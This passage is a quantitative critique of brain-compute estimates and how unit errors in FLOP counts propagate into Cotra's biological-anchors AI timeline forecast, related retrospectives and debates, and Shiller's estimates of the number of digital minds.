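At Sharma's central value for the brain, today's energy supply couldn't power one brain-equivalent per person even if people used it for nothing else. At 1e15, the bottom of his range, it could, which matters for his broader conclusion that physical capacity is not the limit. His projections for 2035 are equally sensitive to the brain estimate. They assume 1e13, 1e14 or 1e15 FLOP per joule, which would require 50, 5 or 0.5 percent of today's energy. Choosing 1e15 instead of 1e16 for the brain, a decision about how to count synaptic events, reduces that share as much as a tenfold improvement in hardware efficiency.

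The claim that brains are more efficient than machines also depends on the estimate of the brain's operations per second. Sharma estimates that biology is about 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than AI hardware in sustained use. If the brain performs 1e14 operations per second on 20 watts, it performs 5e12 per joule and is only five times as efficient as the hardware. If it performs 1e13 operations per second, the hardware is twice as efficient as the brain.

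Other errors have nothing to do with synapses:

- Sharma writes that Earth's present energy, fully allocated, already exceeds the capacity of a Type I civilisation that spends 1 percent on computing. It would provide 2e25 FLOP/s, a fifth of the Type I figure of 1e26.
- He describes it as robust that Earth already has tens of millions of brain-equivalents. His own estimate for 2024 is at most about 1.1 million at the central brain value. The larger number matches a hypothetical case in which computing gets 1 percent of all energy.
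- His efficiency table gives Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chip 4e13 sparse 4-bit operations per joule, but 20 petaflops at his stated power of 1 kilowatt is 2e13. The correction puts Rubin, at 2.5e13, ahead of its predecessor instead of behind it.
- He lowers the hardware's efficiency to allow for cooling, among other losses, then divides by a separate data-centre overhead of 1.3 in his 2024 estimate. This counts cooling twice, though the effect is small.

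Sharma calls the weakest step, the mapping from neural events to FLOPs, "inevitably approximate". He says it could be off by at least a factor of ten either way, and he presents brain-equivalents as a yardstick rather than a count of minds. He also notes that the Landauer limit in his efficiency table is in bit-operations and isn't strictly comparable with the FLOPs in the other rows. But his range for the brain, usually 1e15 to 1e17, leaves out nearly all of the range that counting one FLOP per synaptic event would give.

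### From the Landauer limit to FLOP/s

The Landauer limit on erasing a bit can also serve as the starting point for a brain estimate. One informal calculation uses it to reach 8.5e18 FLOP/s, beginning with the observation that the brain is about one degree Celsius warmer than the rest of the body. The quantity changes its unit at every step:

| Step | Calculation | Change of unit |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the brain by one degree | 4.18 × 1,375 grams × 1 = 5,750 joules | Temperature to energy |
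| Divide by the minimum for an AND gate | 5,750 / 3.4e-21 = 1.7e24 | Energy to logical operations |
| Divide by 200,000 | 1.7e24 / 200,000 = 8.5e18 | Logical operations to FLOPs |
| Read the result as a speed | 8.5e18 FLOP/s | An amount to a rate |

The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation leaves out time. The 5,750 joules are the heat needed to warm the brain by one degree, not the heat it gives off each second. A 20-watt brain takes almost five minutes to produce that much. Starting from 20 joules per second instead gives 5.9e21 logical operations per second and 2.9e16 FLOP/s, about 290 times less than the original answer.

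The energy per gate is a reasonable minimum. An AND gate turns two input bits into one output bit, which is 1 only if both inputs are. If all four combinations of inputs are equally likely, the gate loses about 1.19 bits of information on average. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9e-21 joules, so the minimum for the gate is 3.4e-21 joules. Dividing the brain's energy use by this number assumes that the brain spends all its energy on logic and wastes none, so the result is only an upper limit.

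The 200,000 comes from Carlsmith's warning against judging a V100's speed by its transistors. The chip has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 clock ticks per second. The product is 2e19 transistor-ticks per second, or 200,000 for each of the chip's 1e14 FLOP/s. This ratio isn't the number of logical operations per FLOP, because a gate contains several transistors, many transistors store data, and many don't switch on a given tick.

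Converting the Landauer limit to FLOP/s requires the number of bits erased per FLOP, which depends on the precision and the circuit. At body temperature, 20 watts allows at most 6.7e21 erasures per second. Carlsmith's estimate of 500 erasures for an 8-bit multiplication gives a ceiling of 1.3e19 FLOP/s, and Ma and Guo's figure of 128 erasures for a 64-bit operation gives 5.3e19. The wider operation has the higher ceiling only because Carlsmith's estimate is for an ordinary digital circuit, while Ma and Guo's includes just the bits in two input numbers.

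Including the missing time changes the informal calculation's conclusion. Its author takes the result as agreeing with a separate estimate of 7e19 FLOP/s and concludes that the brain is on a level with the fastest supercomputers, which reach about 1.7e18 FLOP/s. If the time is included and the 200,000 is left unchanged, the brain figure is about a sixtieth of the supercomputer figure.

The separate estimate also goes wrong, by multiplying two operation counts instead of adding them. It assumes that a person knows 100,000 signs, each connected to every other, which makes 5e9 connections, and that each word, at 2.8 words per second, requires both using and updating every connection. The result is 5e9 × 5e9 × 2.8 = 7e19 operations per second. If using and updating a connection each took one operation, the total would be 2 × 5e9 × 2.8 = 2.8e10 operations per second.

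The author calls these calculations back-of-the-envelope and the heat-based figure an upper bound. An upper bound close to an estimate doesn't confirm the estimate, because the true value may be far lower. At 1e14 synaptic events per second, a 20-watt brain uses about 70 million times the Landauer minimum for each event.

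## Carrying a brain estimate into an AI timeline forecast

A brain estimate is often one input to a longer calculation, which can magnify or shrink a unit error in the estimate. The most influential forecast of this kind, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), estimates when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, was interested in Carlsmith's brain estimate largely for this purpose.

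### From the brain's speed to training compute

Cotra starts with about 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain, Carlsmith's central figure. She assumes that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, 1e16, because 2020's network designs were probably less efficient than the brain's. Her main formula is:

Training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*

- *F* is the number of FLOPs the model does per subjective second, about 1e16. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text.
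- *H* is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. It measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse.
- *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in the network, about 3e14.
- *K* and *α* determine how many horizons of experience the training takes, which is *K* × *P*^*α*. Cotra uses 1,700 for *K* and 0.8 for *α*, so the experience grows slightly more slowly than the model.

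Cotra derives the parameter count, *P*, from *F*. In typical networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOPs per input. She expects a model working at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second, partly because people speak about 2.5 words per second and partly because synapses receive 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOPs per parameter per second. She uses about 30. Dividing an *F* of 1e16 by 30 gives roughly 3e14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

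With these values, *P*^*α* is about 4e11, so training takes 6.8e14 horizons. If each horizon lasts 32 seconds, the total is 1e16 × 32 × 6.8e14, or 2e32 FLOP. Cotra's published median for short horizons is about 1e31. That median comes from wide distributions over the inputs, so it needn't equal the product of their central values.

Cotra considers *H* her largest uncertainty. It could be a second if predicting what comes next is most of what a model has to learn. It could be years if the model must learn new skills as efficiently as people do, because evolution selected for that ability over generations that lasted months or years. She therefore gives the formula three ranges of *H* and adds three other "anchors", or ways of estimating training compute from biology:

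| Anchor | Calculation | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain's FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds of growing up, then raised about 1,000-fold | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Main formula, *H* from 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Main formula, but *P* is the 7.5e8 bytes in the human genome and *H* is 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Main formula, *H* from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
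| Long horizon | Main formula, *H* from 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | FLOP/s of all ancestral nervous systems × 1e16 seconds | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. (A widely read summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, has the weights for short and long horizons the wrong way round.)

### How far a unit error moves the date

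Suppose the brain figure is ten times too high because of a mismatched unit. *F* rises tenfold, and since *P* is *F*/30, *P* rises tenfold too. The formula becomes:

Training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × (*F*/30)^*α*

Training compute is therefore proportional to *F*^(1+*α*). If *α* is 0.8, a tenfold error in *F* multiplies training compute by 10^1.8, or about 63. Cotra rounds this to 100, which would be exact if *α* were 1.

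For the other anchors, the error enters only once. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's rate by a duration, and the genome anchor fixes *P* independently of *F*. For the evolution anchor, Cotra gives the average ancestor the nervous system of a nematode worm, with about 7,500 synapses and 10,000 FLOP/s. An error in FLOPs per synaptic event would affect the worm's rate as well, but an error in the human synapse count would not. If the error affects all six anchors, their average shift, weighted as in the table, is 1.6 powers of ten.

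*F* and *P* are easy to confuse, and Cotra's own report mixes them up in one example. She estimates the cost of training a model with 3e9 parameters, 1e11 FLOP/s and a horizon of one hour to learn new video games as quickly as people do. The printed formula has 1e11 where the number of parameters should be, which would give 3.9e26 FLOP, or $3.9 billion at her price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar. Her stated result of 2e25 FLOP and $200 million follows only if 3e9 is used instead.

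To turn a shift in training compute into years, we need the annual growth in effective compute, which is the amount of computation developers can afford, adjusted for improvements in algorithms:

Delay in years = log(shift in training FLOP) / log(annual growth)

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives two values for this growth. Cotra's assumptions implied 3.6-fold a year, and later data from Epoch AI imply 10.7-fold. (Epoch AI's figure for growth in physical compute, excluding improvements in algorithms, is also 3.6-fold.) The table applies the 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold rates to errors in the brain figure under the main formula.

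| Error in the brain figure | Possible cause | Shift in training FLOP | Delay at 3.6-fold growth | Delay at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A MAC counts as two operations for the brain and one for the chip | 3.5 | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| 10 | 10 FLOPs per synaptic event instead of 1 | 63 | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000 | A clock-driven count of the brain instead of an event-driven one | 250,000 | 9.7 years | 5.2 years |

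A tenfold error that enters only once delays the date by 1.8 years at the slower rate and 1.0 year at the faster one.

These delays assume steady growth, but Cotra expected growth to slow after a rapid expansion from 2020 to 2025, so a unit error shifts later forecast dates by more years. After 2025, she assumes that spending doubles every 2 years, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and algorithms double in efficiency every 2 to 3 years. Together these give about 2.5-fold growth a year, so a 63-fold shift takes 4.6 years to make up. She also caps spending on a training run at 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. If spending reached that cap and then grew with GDP at 3 percent a year, total growth would be about 1.8-fold a year and the same shift would take 7 years to make up.

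#### Relabelling everything

As in a direct comparison, a change of unit cancels if the forecaster applies it everywhere, but here the forecaster must also convert the ratio of FLOPs to parameters. If MACs replace FLOPs, *F* falls to 5e15, the ratio falls from 30 to 15 and a dollar buys half as many operations, so *P*, the cost and the date stay the same.

A forecaster who halves *F* and the number of operations per dollar, but leaves the ratio at 30, also halves *P*. The estimated training cost then falls by a factor of 1.7 (2^0.8), although nothing about the brain or the computer has changed.

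### Number formats in the price trend

Cotra doesn't specify a number format for her 2020 figure of 1e17 FLOP per dollar. A V100 that cost $10,000 and ran at full speed for three years would do 1.2e18 16-bit operations per dollar, or 1.5e17 at 32 bits. Her figure could therefore be for 32-bit arithmetic at two thirds of peak speed, or equally for 16-bit arithmetic if idle time and costs other than the chip reduce operations per dollar to a twelfth. Neither format exactly matches Carlsmith's 8-bit operations.

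A unit mismatch in the price of compute moves the forecast date less than one in the brain figure, because the price doesn't affect *P*. If the true number of operations per dollar is ten times lower than the forecast assumes, the date moves by 1.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, compared with 3.2 years for a tenfold error in the brain figure.

The format has a larger effect on the trend. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that the price of peak performance would fall tenfold in 17 years for 32-bit operations, 10 years for 16-bit operations and 5 years for 16-bit fused multiply-adds (MACs done in a single step). Over 20 years, those rates would lower the price 15-fold, 100-fold and 10,000-fold. Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years is equivalent to a tenfold fall every 8.3 years, which is between AI Impacts' rates for ordinary and fused 16-bit operations.

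Part of that spread comes from small datasets. Epoch AI had little confidence in earlier estimates, which *Trends in GPU price performance* found to vary widely. In Epoch AI's larger dataset, operations per dollar double every 2.5 years across 470 GPUs and every 2.3 years for 16-bit operations, with overlapping margins of error. The trends therefore look similar when each series stays in one format, but problems arise when a series switches formats.

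Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) measures that jump separately. Across 47 chips, performance doubled every 2.3 years, and switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores gave a further tenfold increase. Suppose a series begins with 32-bit ratings and ends ten years later with 16-bit tensor ratings. The 2.3-year trend accounts for a 20-fold gain and the switch multiplies it by ten, so the series rises 200-fold, with an apparent doubling time of 1.3 years. Extending the series for another decade would predict another 200-fold gain, which would be ten times too high if no comparable change of format took place.

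The move to 4-bit arithmetic has also made chips appear to improve faster than they do in a constant format. The V100 of 2017 peaks at 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while the Rubin of 2026 peaks at 35,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, 280 times as many. At 16 bits, the Rubin peaks at 4,000 trillion, 32 times as many as the V100. The apparent doubling time is 1.1 years with the change of format and 1.8 years without it.

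The extra speed is real progress for a developer who can train an equally good model with narrower numbers, as DeepSeek did when it moved most of its large multiplications to 8 bits. A forecast of what developers can afford should include this speedup as a separate term with a limit. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would reach a single bit. If the operations in *F* can't use the narrower format, including the speedup will make the forecast date for an affordable model too early.

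Epoch AI also found that memory capacity and bandwidth doubled only every 4 years, so they grew less than sixfold in a decade. If that continues, the memory shortage that brain-sized models face will ease more slowly than the trend in FLOP/s suggests.

### Why the forecast was late

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. Alexander reports that by 2026 most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and he attributes the difference mainly to algorithms, which Cotra had assumed would improve by about 30 percent a year. Epoch AI's estimate is about 200 percent. Alexander takes these comparisons from John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model.

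Correcting algorithmic progress alone would raise Cotra's growth rate from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold a year, which closes about three quarters of the gap to 10.7-fold on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from developers lengthening their training runs each year, which Cotra's model left out. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close.

Her main evidence on algorithms was a study of image-recognition networks, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 percent a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, which they couldn't do for a transformative task. Her adjustment accounts for about 30 percent of the gap between her rate and Epoch AI's (again on a logarithmic scale), and the study's own rate accounts for the rest. Alexander's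 explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task with little left to improve, while progress at the frontier was much faster. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model.

An error in the growth rate matters more than an error in the brain figure because it compounds. Compute growing 10.7-fold a year pulls ahead of compute growing 3.6-fold a year by a factor of 63 in less than four years. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP to train, so reaching the medium-horizon median of 3e34 requires 11.5 more powers of ten. That takes about 21 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one, or until roughly 2041 and 2031. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, he got 2030. A tenfold error in the brain figure would move either of my rough dates by two or three years.

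Alexander also argues that the choice of anchor made little difference, because the high and low anchors cancel out. Keeping only the anchor for a human-sized brain with horizons of hours to days barely changes the forecast. The cancelling happens only in the weighted average, so a forecaster who relied on a high or low anchor alone could get a very different date. The short- and long-horizon medians differ by seven powers of ten, which takes almost 13 years to cover at 3.6-fold growth a year and almost 7 at 10.7-fold.

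The retrospective can't confirm the brain figure either. Researchers can measure how fast compute and algorithms improved between 2020 and 2025, but nobody will know how much compute a transformative model needs until one exists. Alexander's corrected date agrees with what forecasters believed in 2026, which is weaker evidence than an outcome would be. A brain figure ten times too high or too low would still give a date within the range he describes.

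### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander paraphrases him as saying that people keep making estimates from biology and that the method has never worked. In the paraphrase, Yudkowsky also predicts that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another such estimate, no more informative than the current ones, showing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, is 30 years away.

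Yudkowsky expected AI to depend on a change in technique like the one that let people build aeroplanes by 1920, when nobody could in 1900. He argued that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent such a change. If he is right, converting the brain's synaptic events into FLOPs more carefully would not improve the forecast, because the compute required depends on a technique that nobody has yet found. Moravec and Kurzweil, who also compared brain estimates with hardware trends, faced the same difficulty.

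Six years after Cotra's report, Alexander finds no such paradigm change, and progress has mostly followed measurable trends. That favours Cotra's method over Yudkowsky's account of how AI would develop. But Yudkowsky also argued for earlier dates than Cotra's, because if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right that the dates should be earlier, although the reason was that existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected.

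Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the forecast on more modest grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees that nobody is likely to build transformative AI through one enormous training run of the kind Cotra describes, and that compute is probably not the only obstacle, since some tasks may lack suitable training data. He values the model because it shows when compute will be so plentiful that a continued absence of transformative AI would be surprising. On Cotra's projections, developers could afford by 2060 to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks with very long horizons, and by 2100 to perform as much computation as all animals in history have.

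From this he estimated the probability of transformative AI at 10 percent or more by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. He said he would struggle to sympathise with anyone whose estimate for 2036 was below 10 percent or above 50 percent. The upper limit now looks much less secure than the lower one, since many of the forecasts Alexander describes are for dates before 2036.

Bounds like Karnofsky's can tolerate a modest unit error. A tenfold mistake in the brain figure shifts the forecast by 7 years even at the slow growth of Cotra's later decades, and 2060 was about 40 years away at the time. An error of a thousandfold or more is more serious. Replacing an event-driven count of the brain with a clock-driven one would raise the long-horizon median from 1e38 to 2.5e43 FLOP, which is higher than the evolution anchor. Making up the difference would take about 21 years at 1.8-fold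 annual growth, and that would remove most of the margin behind the 2060 figure.

### Forecasts without a brain figure

Several newer methods avoid the conversion. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* keeps Cotra's trends in spending, hardware and algorithms but replaces the brain estimate with neural scaling laws, which describe how a network's errors fall as its training compute rises. It uses these laws to put a bound on the compute needed for human-level performance on a transformative task. Both the requirement and the supply are in machine FLOPs, so comparing them requires no assumption about synapses. The price trend must still use the same number format throughout.

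Alexander compares Cotra's horizons with the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes these measurements. Systems had moved beyond tasks that take seconds and were approaching those that take a day. The AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guessed that AI would begin to improve itself in earnest once it could handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months.

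A forecast based on task length doesn't use FLOPs, but it still depends on conventions. Alexander warns that a horizon on METR's graph doesn't translate perfectly into real work. The choice of threshold task length is also a judgement, though an error in it matters less than it might seem, because raising it from two weeks to three months adds fewer than three doublings.

### Counting digital minds

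The effect of a tenfold error on a forecast date is small because compute grows exponentially. Nothing softens the error when the question is how many minds a given amount of compute could run. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, considers AI systems with traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, which make them candidates for moral concern whether or not they are conscious. One of his two methods projects the total capacity of AI chips and assumes that a small share of it goes to such systems. In outline:

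Number of minds = share of compute × total compute / compute per mind

The number is inversely proportional to the compute per mind, so a tenfold error in that compute changes the number tenfold. The same is true of Sharma's brain-equivalents.

Shiller's benchmark for one mind is Llama-2 7B, a small language model from Meta, rather than a brain. With 0.01 percent of compute and moderate growth, he gets 44 million minds in 2030 and 532 million in 2035. With 0.1 percent and faster growth, he gets 508 million in 2030 and 13.8 billion in 2035.

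To see how much the benchmark matters, suppose Llama-2 7B generates 10 tokens per second. At two FLOPs per parameter per token, its 7 billion parameters require about 1.4e11 FLOP/s, roughly 1/7,000 of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 1e15 FLOP/s. If each mind needed 1e15 FLOP/s instead, the 44 million minds forecast for 2030 would fall to about 6,000, and at Cotra's 1e16 to about 600.

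The choice could also affect one of Shiller's main conclusions, that compute is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds. His other method estimates demand from the ways people might use such systems, and gives a median of 253 million minds in 2035. His moderate scenario, again assuming 10 tokens per second, implies about 7e23 FLOP/s of total capacity that year. Running all 253 million minds at once would take about a third of that capacity at 1e15 FLOP/s each, and more than three times the capacity at 1e16. Minds that are active at different times could share hardware, and Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for only 6 hours a week. If every mind were active for 6 hours a week and those hours were evenly spread, they would need about 1 percent of capacity at 1e15 and 12 percent at 1e16.

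The same error looks smaller in a forecast of a date. In Shiller's moderate scenario, the number of minds grows twelvefold between 2030 and 2035. If each mind needs ten times as much compute as he assumes, the population in any year is a tenth of his estimate, but it still reaches his 2030 figure before 2035.
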